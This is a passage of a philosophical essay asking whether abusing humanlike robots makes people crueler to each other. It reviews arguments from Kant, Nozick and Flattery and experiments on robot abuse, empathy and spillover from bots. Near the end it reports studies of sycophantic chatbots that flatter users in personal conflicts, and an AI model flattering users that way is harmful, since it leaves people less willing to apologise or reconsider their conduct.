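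Johnson and Verdicchio make a better point when they doubt that even violence to animals spreads to people, as the philosopher John Danaher reports in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Are robots like animals* (2019). Farmers and abattoir workers do violence of a sort to animals, yet many of them are not violent to people. Danaher agrees with Johnson and Verdicchio that the comparison with animals is probably unnecessary here, because how people treat robots may have its own effects, which only evidence about robots can show. If he is right, those who make the corruption argument can drop the comparison without contradicting themselves. They would lose some of the plausibility it gave their argument, though, because the idea that tormenting animals hardens people is older and more familiar than the idea that hitting machines does.

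Paula Sweeney's objection is harder to answer because it concerns what people believe. We think an animal's pain behaviour comes from pain, whereas we explicitly believe a robot's does not. Our habits may depend on such beliefs. Someone who gets used to smashing things he believes are unfeeling may acquire only the habit of smashing such things, because he has had no practice at hurting anything he believes can be hurt.

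Flattery replies that moral reactions often depend little on what we believe about sentience. They respond mainly to behaviour, so people can recoil from the mistreatment of a robot while being quite sure that it feels nothing. He therefore expects Carl's reactions to wear down regardless of what Carl believes.

The reply is not enough, because a belief that fails to prevent a reaction may still influence what a person learns from suppressing that reaction. Someone watching a play may feel real distress at a stage murder but override his impulse to help because he knows that the victim is an actor. We do not expect this to make him less likely to help if he sees a real stabbing on the way home. His knowledge did not stop the distress, but it apparently kept what he learned from carrying over to real violence, and Carl's knowledge might do the same.

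Sweeney makes a similar comparison with fiction. On her account, a social robot is a mechanical object onto which we project a fictional character, and we react to that character much as we react to characters in films. We may leave the cinema in tears and be laughing minutes later. But Carl, unlike a cinema audience, strikes the blows himself and does not give in to his pity. Someone playing a violent video game is a closer match, but Carl uses his fists on a body in the same room.

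### Keeping people and machines apart

The philosopher Robert Sparrow discussed a much narrower form of the argument, that the rape of female robots would make the rape of women more likely. In a 2017 passage that Flattery quotes, Sparrow writes that the rape of a robot could "function as an advertisement for real rape" only if it referred to real rape. He was partly defending the argument, but his remark suggests an objection. Perhaps abusing a robot makes someone more likely to abuse people only if the robot represents a person in his mind. If so, someone who avoids thinking of any person while he smashes a robot would not become more likely to abuse people.

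Flattery thinks this fails either way. We do not always consciously think of people when we deal with robots, so he considers whether we do so unconsciously. If we do not, people have moral reactions to robots without thinking of anyone, and the principle seems false. If we do, taking care is useless, because merely seeing a humanlike machine makes us think of a person.

The second half of this reply is better than the first. The principle concerns when abuse of replicas carries over to people, so someone who accepts it could still agree that people pity robots without representing anyone. He would only deny that suppressing such pity makes them crueler to people. But even if the principle is true and might excuse an engineer who thinks only of joints and motors, it does not help Carl. He enjoys beating the replica because it looks and sounds like a woman begging him to stop, so it is hard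 to believe that he isn't thinking of a woman at all.

Robert Nozick had raised a more general doubt about animals in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asked why killing animals for fun, if it were all right in itself, should brutalise someone who sees a clear line between animals and persons and keeps it in mind as he acts. He also asked whether butchers commit more murders than other people who have knives around. Someone who enjoys hitting a baseball with a bat, he argued, is not noticeably more likely to hit a person's head, because he understands the difference. Nozick allowed that only evidence could show whether killing animals has such effects, but he found it puzzling that it should.

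Nozick's own purpose was to defend animals. If damage to human character cannot explain why killing them for fun is wrong, then it is probably wrong because of what it does to them. This explanation is not available in Carl's case, since nothing is bad for the replica. Nozick's reasoning therefore implies that a clear-headed owner may do as he likes with a replica.

Flattery's mechanism may answer Nozick's puzzle. Batting practice cannot wear down pity, because a baseball does not scream and nobody has to overcome any pity to hit one. A replica does scream, so Carl's reactions to both persons and things can grow duller even while he believes firmly in the difference, because those reactions do not depend on his beliefs. Butchers are a better example for Nozick than the baseball, because an animal shows fear at slaughter. Kant made the opposite guess about butchers, whom he thought too hardened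 to sit on juries.

Nozick's condition also requires a person to keep the line in mind as he acts, which people do not always manage when they are drunk, angry or frightened. Small children may not be able to draw the line at all, so Darling's toddler is a more worrying case than a philosophical adult. Even if Nozick is right about careful people, a parent still has reason to stop the toddler, and a legislator would have to consider everyone else who might own such a machine. But these concerns give Carl no reason to stop if he is as careful as he thinks.

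### Alcohol and stressful jobs

None of these objections addresses the second premise, but it too has awkward consequences. If we ought to avoid whatever makes us more likely to treat people badly, then it seems we ought to avoid having more than one or two drinks, and perhaps working in high-stress jobs such as policing. A law based on the same principle would have to ban them. Flattery agrees that this would clearly go too far.

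He replies that the argument about robots by itself gives no reason to ban "pilsners and police officers", or even most robots, since it mainly concerns robots that closely resemble humans or other sentient animals. He adds that the same worry arises for indirect arguments about animals and for many other moral principles, and that it is hard to decide how much of morality the law should enforce. These points are true, but they don't explain why a risk we accept from beer should count against beating a replica.

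A better answer uses Flattery's own view that the second premise states a reason that other reasons can outweigh. Moderate drinking gives many people pleasure and company, and a town without police would be dangerous. These benefits may justify some risk of bad behaviour. The only benefit of Carl's beatings is his own pleasure, so a fairly small risk to other people might be enough to make them wrong.

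This answer makes the size of the risk important. If the beatings raise it only trivially, Carl can say that his evenings matter to him as much as a third glass of wine matters to someone else. Perhaps pleasure in beating the likeness of a screaming woman should not count in his favour, but that objection condemns the pleasure itself, regardless of its effects, and so relies on the vice argument.

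### Whether kindness carries over too

If cruelty to machines can spread to people, kindness might spread as well. Kant thought kindness to animals did, and Anderson quotes his lectures, which say that tender feelings towards animals "develop humane feelings towards mankind." Coghlan and colleagues, whom Flattery lists among those who defend the argument at least to some extent, consider both effects for social robots. They focus on robots that resemble animals, and find some reason to think that these could affect people's characters for better or worse, especially in children's moral development and in how people respond to living animals.

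With little change, Flattery's mechanism can also explain how kindness to replicas might lead to kindness to people. Someone who acts on a moral reaction instead of suppressing it may be strengthening it. When Ben's replica looks downcast, he sits beside it and asks what is wrong, which may make him quicker to ask a friend the same question. Flattery allows that robots that seem sentient might improve some people's characters in special cases where other methods are not feasible.

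However, kindness to a machine may be poor practice for kindness to people. A friend in distress can be tedious or ungrateful, and may need help at three in the morning. A manufacturer has good reason to leave such traits out of a replica, so Ben may be practising only the easy parts of kindness. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist whose view Flattery reports, fears instead that treating robots like humans diverts care and limited resources from the people who ought to receive them. Ben might, for example, console a machine on an evening he could have spent with his friends.

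Good effects would also support a weaker conclusion than bad ones. We have a reason to forbid beating replicas if it makes people dangerous, but only a reason to encourage kindness to them if it makes people kinder. Someone who ignores his replica and visits his grandmother instead has done nothing wrong.

### What if abuse made people gentler?

Abusing replicas could also make people less cruel to each other, the opposite of what Darling, Anderson and Flattery fear. Allen Wood raised this possibility for animals in his objection to Kant, and it is at least as conceivable for replicas.

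Abusing replicas could make people more or less likely to be cruel to other people. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 people abuse replicas and that, without the abuse, 2% of them would each commit one cruel act against a person in a given year, or 20 acts in total. If the abuse raises each person's risk by a tenth, to 2.2%, there will be 22 acts, and two more people will suffer. If it lowers the risk by a tenth, to 1.8%, there will be 18 acts, and two fewer will suffer.

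If there are 22 acts, Flattery's first premise is true of this group, and the corruption argument counts against abusing replicas. If there are 18, the premise is false, and the concern for people that motivated the argument becomes a reason for the abuse. The second premise still does not require anyone to abuse a replica, because a person who refrains stays at 2% and has not made himself more dangerous. But anyone who cares only about the number of victims should prefer 18 to 20, and would have to welcome Carl's evenings in the basement.

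An average can also hide effects that cancel out. Suppose the abuse raises the risk by a tenth for half of the group and lowers it by a tenth for the other half. The first 500 people commit 11 acts instead of 10, and the other 500 commit 9. The total is still 20, so a study that compared only the totals would find no effect. A law against the abuse would prevent no acts on balance, although each person in the first half would have a reason to stop.

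Even a harmful effect of this size is small for any one person. A rise from 2% to 2.2% means one additional cruel act a year for every 500 abusers. That would be a strong reason to stop all 500 if the act were a murder, but not if it were an insult. The first premise doesn't specify how serious the resulting mistreatment is, and the worst Anderson's bully did was call a man pudgy.

Anderson's precautionary rule faces the same difficulty. She would require respectful treatment of machines if there were any chance that people would otherwise treat each other worse. But there is also some chance that abusing machines would keep some people from hurting others, so the same caution could be a reason to permit it. Choosing between the two requires evidence about which effect is more likely and how large each would be. Someone who is sure that Carl should stop even if there would be only 18 acts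 must have a different reason.

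## How people react when robots are abused

Flattery's mechanism works only if people have moral reactions to machines they believe feel nothing. Carl's pity for his machine can't wear down if he never felt any. Researchers have looked for such reactions by asking people what they think of robot abuse, measuring what they feel as they watch it, and testing whether they will commit it themselves. Many people condemn the abuse of a robot and feel bad about it, but they will usually carry it out if an experimenter tells them to.

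### Anger, guilt and arousal

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, showed 201 adults one of three videos, each about 35 seconds long. In one, a person tears the legs off a spider-like robot one by one. In the other two, people laugh as they kick and push a robot until it falls. The robot is a simple two-legged machine in one of these videos and a humanoid, the Unitree G1, in the other. People who saw either upright robot reported about 1.1 points more anger than people who saw the spider, a difference of a little over half the standard deviation of the ratings. Anger was about the same for the two upright robots.

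This could mean that people get angrier when the victim resembles them, but the abusers also behaved differently from one video to the next. Some viewers assumed that the person removing a robot's legs one at a time was an engineer running a test, whereas people who laugh as they knock something over look like bullies. The viewers may have been angrier about the laughter than about the blows to a humanlike body, and the experiment can't separate the two because no video showed anyone kicking the spider robot.

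*Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) had already reported other measurements from almost certainly the same 201 people, since the ages, sexes and average anger match. The two papers therefore report one experiment, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Viewers of the two-legged robot felt more guilt (3.46 on average) than viewers of the spider (2.70). Viewers of the humanoid averaged 3.15, which was not significantly higher than the average for the spider. The researchers interpret this guilt as discomfort at standing by, because the viewers had only watched.

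Software also tracked the viewers' faces through their webcams and counted brief expressions of anger. The average per viewer was 0.42 for the two-legged robot, 0.06 for the humanoid and 0.01 for the spider. People who watched the humanoid reported about as much anger as those who watched the two-legged robot, but hardly any of them showed it. The average across all viewers was 0.16, so at least five in six showed no such expression. Either the software misses many angry expressions, or the anger people report is often too mild to show on their faces.

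The viewers' written comments show more directly that people can react without believing that the robot suffers. One person who saw an upright robot wrote that "it seemed cruel, although it is still a machine, without feelings." Another thought that dismembering the spider was morally acceptable but "still felt hurt seeing it" and could not explain why. Both had the kind of moral reaction that Flattery describes, and knew that they did not believe the robot was suffering.

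In an earlier study, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and her colleagues showed people a video of someone torturing Pleo, a robot dinosaur. According to a summary by Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, the viewers became physiologically aroused and expressed concern for Pleo. In a later experiment, researchers scanned people's brains while they watched someone mistreat either a human being or Pleo. Chin, Haring and Kim (2023) report in *Understanding the neural mechanisms of empathy toward robots to shape future applications* that both produced similar patterns of activity in regions involved in emotion, including the amygdala and the insula. Yang and colleagues (2025) report that the activity was stronger for the human victim. The amygdala and the insula respond to many kinds of emotional events, so the scans do not show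 that people felt the same thing for the dinosaur as for the human being. But they make it less likely that viewers only say they are upset because they think they should be.

### Is it as wrong as abusing a person?

We learn little from asking people how wrong it is to kick a robot unless we also know how wrong they think it is to kick a person the same way. In 2019, a special-effects company filmed people bullying an actor, then replaced him with a computer-generated copy of Atlas, a humanoid robot made by Boston Dynamics. Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, cut both versions into clips and analysed the answers of 127 people, 59 of whom watched the human victim and 68 the robot. Each person rated 14 clips of abuse, ranging from insults to gunfire, on a scale from 1 ("forbidden") through 2 ("unacceptable") and 3 ("frowned upon") up to 7 ("required").

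The average was 2.40 for the human victim and 2.53 for the robot, which was not a statistically significant difference. Bartneck and Keijsers conclude that the participants considered mistreating a robot as immoral as abusing a human being, but their result doesn't support that strong a claim. The scale measures whether an act is allowed, and two acts can both be unacceptable although one is far worse. Most people would call both breaking a window and breaking an arm unacceptable, for example. The researchers also excluded 39 people, most of them because they found the footage unrealistic, and those people were less inclined than the rest to attribute minds to things. With them included, the difference grew to 0.20 and was close to statistically significant. The researchers also didn't tell participants whether the robot could feel pain, so some may have thought that it could.

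In two further clips the victim fights back. People found this less acceptable from the robot (2.99) than from the human (3.74), although the movements were identical. Bartneck and Keijsers argue that if people condemned abusive behaviour whoever the victim was, they would have judged both counterattacks alike. The researchers therefore think it more likely that people condemned the abuse of the robot in the earlier clips because they saw the robot as humanlike.

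That inference is doubtful. Someone can condemn unprovoked violence against anything and still think that only a being with moral standing may use violence to defend itself. Such a person would give the ratings Bartneck and Keijsers collected. An older study they cite found a similar mix of views among 15-year-olds who had met a humanoid robot called Robovie. Slightly more than half thought it wrong to lock the robot in a closet or eventually crush it, but fewer than one in ten objected to people owning and selling it.

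Chin and colleagues describe a study in which people considered bullying robots wrong but were less likely to intervene for a robot than for a human victim.

### What people believe about the victim

Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, asked people directly whether a robot could feel pain. In two experiments, 429 and 677 participants read a short text about a robot called George. Half read that George could detect and show emotions, and half that he had no emotional abilities. In each group, some then read that Dr. Richardson regularly oiled George's circuits, and others that Dr. Richardson regularly stabbed a scalpel into George's sensors.

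On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement that George could feel pain was below 3 in every group. The stabbing raised it slightly. In the second experiment, it rose from 2.14 to 2.73 for the robot with emotional abilities and from 1.34 to 1.57 for the one without. Psychologists call this effect a "harm-made mind". The theory is that people understand a wrong as one party making another suffer, so when they see a wrong without a sufferer, they tend to imagine one.

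The participants also rated the doctor's conduct from 1 ("extremely wrong") to 7 ("extremely right"). Oiling the robot scored about 5.1 in both experiments, and stabbing it scored 2.33 in the first and 2.72 in the second. Describing George as having emotional abilities raised the pain ratings considerably but had no detectable effect on these moral ratings. If people condemned the stabbing because they thought it hurt the robot, they should have condemned it more when the robot seemed more able to feel pain, so their disapproval seems to rest largely on something else.

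In the first experiment, the doctor stabs the robot out of envy of its creator, so readers may have objected out of respect for somebody else's work. In the second, the doctor built George himself and stabs him because he is bored with the upkeep, and readers still thought it wrong. The second experiment is closer to Carl's case, in which a man mistreats something that belongs to him.

Wieringa and colleagues also asked about 18 other mental capacities, such as feeling fear or making plans, and the stabbing seemed to have no effect on the average rating. They argue that people both humanise and dehumanise a robot when someone harms it on purpose, and that these two effects cancelled out. People who granted George more pain also granted him more of a mind in general, so by raising the pain ratings, the stabbing raised his perceived mind by 0.13 points. But among people who gave the same pain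 rating, those who had read about the stabbing granted him 0.18 points less mind than those who had read about the oiling. The sum, −0.05, is indistinguishable from zero. In the second experiment the two effects were 0.20 and −0.21.

The researchers suggest that denying a victim's mind helps to justify the harm. That would fit Carl better than their participants, who had harmed nobody and had nothing to justify. They also suggest that people automatically see a suffering victim and then, given time, correct themselves. Both explanations go beyond the data, because the researchers did not vary the pain ratings independently, and the split into two effects comes from a statistical model. *Improving Evaluations of Advanced Robots* (2022) found something similar in two online experiments on a different question. A robot in a harmful situation drew more empathy, which made people like it more,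 but the situation also separately made them like it less.

The largest effect was on how participants judged the doctor. They rated him as much less caring and helpful towards others in general when he stabbed the robot. Whether he stabbed it accounted for more than a third of the variation in these ratings in the first experiment and more than a fifth in the second, but only one or two per cent of the variation in the pain ratings. Many of Yang's viewers also reacted mainly to what the abuse suggested about the person. "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" one of them wrote. Both results show that others expect such a man to treat people worse, but not that he does. Participants might also have thought equally badly of a doctor who stabbed his own radio every day.

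Being kind to a robot may also change what people believe about it. Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017), in *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, had 129 people in Japan read about a relative's humanlike household robot that had broken down. Those who imagined repairing it thought it more capable of feeling pleasure than those who imagined only moving it to the next room. They were also more reluctant to throw it away, but no more reluctant to hit it. These effects disappeared when readers imagined watching the relative repair it. Ben has looked after his machine for a long time, so he may find it harder than an onlooker would to keep believing that it feels nothing.

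### What people will do to a robot

Marieke Wieringa also had people mistreat a real robot. In experiments that Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?* summarises, participants violently shook a robot that sometimes made pitiful sounds and sometimes did not respond. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* adds that it sometimes enlarged its eyes to look sad. People felt guiltier when the robot seemed distressed and were less willing to shake it again. In one experiment, they could choose between shaking the robot and doing a boring task, and the longer they shook it, the less of the task they had to do. Most had no problem shaking a silent robot but chose the boring task once the robot began to cry. The university does not say how many people took part or how large the differences were.

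This is better evidence than a questionnaire, because the participants gave something up to spare the robot. But they may have acted out of irritation rather than pity, since crying is unpleasant to hear and people will also go to some trouble to silence a car alarm. To distinguish the two motives, an experimenter would need to compare the crying robot with one that makes an equally unpleasant buzz. The guilt that people reported suggests pity, since an irritating noise doesn't normally make people feel guilty.

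Horstmann and colleagues had studied a milder act, switching a robot off. In their experiment, 85 people, nearly all of them students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions about their tastes. A voice over the loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot begged about half of them not to and said it was scared. Of the 43 people who heard this plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with 1 of the 42 who did not. Those who switched it off despite the plea took 10 seconds on average, while those who heard no plea took less than 5.

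The plea had an effect, although 30 of the 43 people who heard it still switched the robot off. Those who left it on gave various reasons. Some felt sorry for it or did not want to act against its will. Others were curious whether it would go on talking, were afraid of operating it wrongly, or said they had been free to choose. People hesitated longest, for more than 14 seconds, when the robot had been businesslike throughout and then suddenly begged. When a chatty robot that told jokes about itself made the same plea, they took about 6 seconds. The researchers suspect that the plea clashed with people's impression of the businesslike robot, in which case some of the hesitation came from confusion rather than pity.

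The same doubt applies to an experiment by Kate Darling and her colleagues, who asked people to strike a small bug-shaped robot with a hammer. Wieringa and colleagues report that people hesitated more if they had first read a story about the robot's preferences and experiences. This is striking because a made-up story does not give a machine feelings. But people may have hesitated because they felt for the robot, or because they wondered why the experimenters had given them the story before asking them to strike it.

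People who are reluctant to abuse a robot usually continue when an experimenter insists. The best-known case is a robot version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants believed they were giving another person increasingly strong electric shocks for mistakes in a memory test. In *Robot Abuse*, Bartneck, Chioke and colleagues (2005) replaced that person with a robot. It had an expressive face and arms that shook harder as the voltage rose, and it played scripted lines such as "Please, please stop." If participants wanted to stop, the experimenter urged them up to three times to continue. All 20 participants, students or employees of a Dutch university, went on to the maximum of 450 volts, compared with 40% in the version of Milgram's study that the researchers copied.

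Bartneck and colleagues concluded that people have fewer concerns about abusing robots than about abusing other people. That is surely true, but the comparison is rough. The researchers did not test a human learner themselves and instead used Milgram's published figures, which came from a different country and an earlier generation. Bartneck and Hu (2008), reporting the experiment again in *Exploring the abuse of robots*, concede that there may be a ceiling effect, because everyone reached 450 volts and nobody knows how much further they would have gone. They also mention an experiment by Mel Slater and colleagues in which 17 of 20 participants gave the strongest shock to a learner who was a character in virtual reality.

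The participants showed compassion for the robot and shocked it anyway, which is the most interesting detail for the corruption argument. They overrode a moral reaction, as Flattery's mechanism requires and as Carl does without anyone urging him.

Bartneck and Hu then made the task harsher. They gave 25 design students a hammer and told them to kill a crawling toy robot, supposedly to stop it passing its poor genes to the next generation of robots. Horstmann and colleagues report that everyone complied, and that most participants giggled or laughed as they struck. Milgram's participants sometimes laughed too, so the laughter may have been a release of tension. People hit the robot a different number of times depending on how cleverly it had followed a torch beam, but each group had only five to nine people. The researchers also wanted to measure hesitation, but a camera fault lost the sound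 for two thirds of the participants.

In 2020 Bartneck and Keijsers themselves questioned what such experiments measure. People who destroy a cheap, simple robot when an experimenter tells them to may only be showing obedience. Outside the laboratory, people attack robots without being told to. In 2015 unknown attackers in Philadelphia beheaded hitchBOT, a robot that was hitchhiking across the United States, and many people mourned it on social media. Chin and colleagues describe research on children between five and nine who insulted a robot, blocked its way or kicked it. More than half said that the robot could perceive what they were doing, and some wanted to see how it would react. So believing that a robot notices abuse does not reliably stop people from abusing it.

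### Why reluctance does not predict cruelty

People's reluctance to hurt robots shows that they have a reaction they could suppress, but not what suppressing it would do to them. The results therefore don't support the corruption argument, which holds that hurting robots damages the people who do it. Each experiment took place on one occasion, most lasted minutes, and none followed up with the participants afterward.

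If Flattery is right, the people at risk are those who felt sorry for the robot and carried on, like the 20 who gave it 450 volts. Those who refuse are the wrong people to study, because a participant who does the boring task to spare a crying robot has acted on her pity instead of suppressing it. Researchers would need to find out whether those who carried on were any harder on their colleagues the following week, though one evening's obedience would probably have been too little to change them.

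An absence of reluctance proves just as little. Most people shook the silent robot without qualms, but this doesn't show that they are callous, because a silent robot gives them no more reason for pity than an ordinary object does. Someone who feels nothing when a robot cries is more worrying, but he may have been cold before he ever dealt with robots. Tanibe and colleagues gave their participants a questionnaire on psychopathy, a trait marked by callousness towards others, before they read the story about the broken robot. Those with higher scores thought the robot less capable of pleasure and were less inclined to say that people should protect it from harm. If a survey found that people who beat robots also treat other people badly, a trait like this could explain both, so the survey would not show that beating robots had made them worse.

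The experiments are relevant to Sweeney's objection about belief. The comments of Yang's viewers show that people can believe a machine feels nothing and still have some moral reactions to it. But none of the experiments tested whether that belief limits what people learn from overriding such a reaction.

### Does a closer likeness draw more pity?

Anderson and Flattery expect the corruption argument to grow stronger as machines become more humanlike. That would require people's reactions to grow stronger too, and there is some evidence that they do. Chin and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Riek and colleagues, who found that people empathise more with human-looking robots than with mechanical-looking ones. Kuster and Swiderska (2020), in *Seeing the mind of robots*, cite the same study but add that people may reject artificial partners that become too humanlike.

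The roboticist Masahiro Mori had predicted such a reversal. According to his "uncanny valley" hypothesis, people warm to robots that look more humanlike, but find them repellent when the likeness is almost perfect. If repulsion drives out pity, a replica of Anna with a slight flaw might get less sympathy than a metal robot with two lights for eyes.

In a passage about people's empathy for robots, Chin and colleagues write that the opposite effect seems to occur with a nearly human-identical android, which "is perceived less empathetic than a more machine-like robot". The experiment they cite measured how much empathy the robot seemed to have, although the passage could naturally be read as saying that people feel less for the android. In that experiment, *Appearance of a Robot Affects the Impact of its Behaviour*, Złotowski, Sumioka and colleagues (2016) asked people how far they agreed with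 the statement "I think the robot understands my feelings."

Their 58 participants, all Japanese students, had to persuade a robot to give them a job. Half faced Geminoid HI-2, an android built as a copy of a real man, and half faced Robovie R2, which has a head and hands but is obviously a machine. The android scored 3.43 out of 7 and Robovie 4.02, a difference just at the threshold of statistical significance. The gap came mainly from the cases in which the robot was encouraging. Robovie scored 4.93 when it nodded and made approving noises, and 3.12 when it shook its head or sounded bored. The android's score was much the same however it behaved. Nobody harmed either robot, so the experiment didn't test whether people would pity an android less.

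In the 2025 study by Yang and colleagues, viewers found the two-legged robot the eeriest of the three. Their faces showed the most anger when it was abused, and they reported as much anger as they did for the humanoid. This is evidence against the idea that eeriness keeps people from feeling concern, and the researchers conclude that the uncanny valley heightens people's wish to protect a robot. But the study used only one robot at each level of likeness, so anything peculiar to that robot or its video could explain the result. It is also unclear whether the two-legged robot belongs in the valley, since viewers did not rate it significantly less humanlike than the humanoid.

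Partial likeness may also invite abuse. Nazir, Lebrun and Li (2023), in *Improving the acceptability of social robots*, suggest that people turn aggressive towards robots that they can compare with themselves and judge inferior. They showed people cartoon robots that walked, hopped on one leg, rolled or floated, and asked whether a group would include, ignore, exclude or attack such a robot if it approached. People expected groups to be most welcoming to the robots that they also credited with the most creativity, intelligence and similar qualities. Among robots that moved in ways a human body can, the more humanlike ones did better on both measures, so walkers did better than hoppers. But the floating robots, which looked least human, scored highest on these qualities. Nazir and colleagues therefore advise designers to give robots abilities that people cannot compare with their own, unless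 the robot mimics a human being perfectly. The exception for perfect copies is conjecture, because the most humanlike robot in the study was a drawing with two legs and five-fingered hands. The participants were also predicting what other people would do.

None of these experiments used a robot as humanlike as the replicas of Anna. The robots that people watched, shook, shocked or switched off were a spider on metal legs, a plastic dinosaur, some toy bugs and a few humanoids that no one could mistake for a person. Even Geminoid, which has a human face, spoke with a synthetic voice and moved jerkily. That mismatch may explain its low score, and a convincing duplicate would not have it. In 2005, Bartneck and colleagues asked whether people in their shock experiment would treat humanlike androids differently from mechanical robots, and suggested varying the likeness next.

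These results can't simply be extrapolated to a duplicate, because anyone who looks at the Unitree robot can see that it is a machine. A replica of Anna would look and sound to Carl like a woman in pain, even though he knows it is a machine. If moral reactions depend mostly on what people see and hear, people should react to the replica nearly as they would to a human victim. If knowing that it is a machine can weaken those reactions, as the lower ratings of George's mind might suggest, an owner who has lived with it for a year may feel very little. An experiment could test this by showing everyone the same film of someone beating a woman as she begs him to stop, and telling half the audience that she is a machine.

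## Does treatment of machines carry over to people?

The corruption argument works only if regularly abusing humanlike machines makes people more likely to mistreat other people. In principle, an experimenter could test this by randomly assigning half of a group to beat a replica every evening for some months, then comparing how the two halves treated their colleagues. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, or even a short one in which participants torment a humanlike machine and then deal with a person. Lima and Morisseau (2025), in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, still call for controlled and long-term studies of whether people who are aggressive towards AI assistants later behave the same way towards real people.

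Researchers have found some carry-over to people from milder dealings with machines. Most of it seems to come from dealing with a machine at all, or from how the machine behaved, rather than from treating it badly.

### Ten rounds with a bot

The largest experiments used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player earns most by defecting while the other cooperates and least by cooperating while the other defects, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) had 4,171 American adults play the game in two experiments that they preregistered, recording their plans before collecting any data.

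Participants played ten rounds with a partner described as either a bot or another person. A simple program made the partner's choices in both cases, so the two groups faced the same behaviour under different labels. Everyone then played ten more rounds with a new partner, who was almost always a real participant.

In the first experiment, people who had started with a bot cooperated less with the new person than people who had started with a supposed human. The odds ratio was 0.48, where 1 would mean no difference between the groups. The odds of cooperating are the chance of cooperating divided by the chance of defecting, and the odds ratio here is the bot group's odds divided by the other group's. As a hypothetical example, if someone who started with a supposed human cooperated in 60% of the later rounds, their odds would be 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying 1.5 by 0.48 gives odds of 0.72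 for someone who started with a bot, which means cooperating in about 42% of rounds.

The design of the first experiment may have exaggerated this difference. Each participant's new partner had been through the same condition, so two people who had both just played a bot could make each other less cooperative. People who had started with a bot were also more likely to suspect that their new partner was not a real person, and may have cooperated less for that reason. In the second experiment, Harrell and Traeger paired people regardless of their earlier condition, and the two groups no longer differed in their suspicions. The odds ratio was 0.74, which in the invented example means cooperating in about 53% of rounds instead of 60%.

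The first partner's strategy also affected how much people cooperated with the new person. Some partners always cooperated, some always defected, some chose at random, and some played "tit for tat", cooperating in the first round and then copying the participant's previous choice. In the first experiment, the odds of cooperating with the new person were about three times as high after a tit-for-tat partner as after a random one, and nearly twice as high after a partner who always cooperated. After a partner who always defected, people began at about the same level as those who had met a random partner, but their cooperation then dropped. In the second experiment, the benefits of a cooperative partner faded within about five rounds, while the harm done by a defecting partner emerged by the fourth round and lasted. There was no sign that any of these effects depended on whether the first partner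 was supposedly a bot or a human.

So people pick up cooperative and uncooperative behaviour from a machine much as they do from a person. But the corruption argument is about the effect of mistreating a machine, not of being treated well or badly by one. The nearest thing to mistreatment in the game is that participants exploited an always-cooperative bot more than an equally cooperative supposed human. We cannot tell from the published odds ratios whether this carried over to the next partner. They adjust for how cooperative each participant was in the first ten rounds, so the difference they measure isn't simply a habit of defecting learned on bots. Unadjusted figures would not settle the matter either, since generous people tend to be generous to both partners.

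The second experiment also measured empathy. After learning what their first partner was, but before playing, participants said how compassionate they felt towards it and how much they were trying to see things from its point of view. They reported less empathy for a bot than for a supposed human, and those who reported less empathy later cooperated less with the new person. When Harrell and Traeger adjusted for empathy, the odds ratio rose from 0.74 to 0.82, so lower empathy may explain part of the effect.

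This differs from the process Flattery describes, in which people wear down their pity by overriding it. Harrell and Traeger's participants felt little for the bot before they had done anything to it, and some of that indifference may have lasted into the next game. Carl is unlikely to feel so little for his machine, at least at first. Harrell and Traeger suggest that robots that look more human might draw more empathy and cooperation than their bots did. If so, a closer likeness would weaken the effect they found, although Anderson expected it to strengthen the corruption argument.

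It is also unclear whether playing with bots made anyone less cooperative. Harrell and Traeger compared people who had just played a bot with people who thought they had just played a human, but had no control group that had played neither. Ten rounds with a supposed human may have made people more cooperative than usual, while ten rounds with a bot may have had no effect.

Even if the bots did lower cooperation, they were very unlike humanlike replicas. Each was a simple program with a picture of a robot on the screen. It had no body, could not speak, and showed no sign of pain. Defecting against it reduced its imaginary earnings. The experiments make it more plausible that dealings with machines can affect how people treat each other a few minutes later, but they did not test cruelty, because nobody abused the bots.

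### Harsher ratings and more hostile emails

In two preregistered experiments with 1,261 people, participants who had worked with an AI rated someone else's work lower than those who had worked with what they took to be another person (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024, *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*). They did so even when they believed that the person they were rating would never see the ratings. *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds that the partner was GPT-4 in both conditions, presented either as an AI or as a human called Alex. The ratings differed by 0.24 standard deviations, which means that if one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had worked with an AI would be the harsher judge about 57% of the time, instead of 50%.

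People who thought they were talking to an AI also used more demanding language. Gu and colleagues suspect that such habits carry over to conversations with people, and call this "norm leakage". A chatbot complies with a curt order as readily as with a polite request, so users stop bothering to be polite. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how long such effects last or how large they are outside the laboratory. They add that people may be brusque only with machines and stay polite to other people, especially those close to them.

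Norm leakage would be similar to the effect the corruption argument predicts, but milder. It concerns manners and requires no cruelty, since a user can be curt without wishing to demean anyone. If it happens, it is a reason to be wary of ordinary chatbots as well as of beating replicas.

Machines can also affect how people treat each other when nobody is rude to the machines. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2026) reports two randomised experiments in which exposure to AI changed the language that human teammates shared, what they paid attention to and how well they bonded. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes experiments in which people consulted chatbots about personal conflicts. Those who got flattering answers were less likely to say they should apologise or change their behaviour.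 So even if Ben treats his replica gently, he might become harder to live with because it always takes his side.

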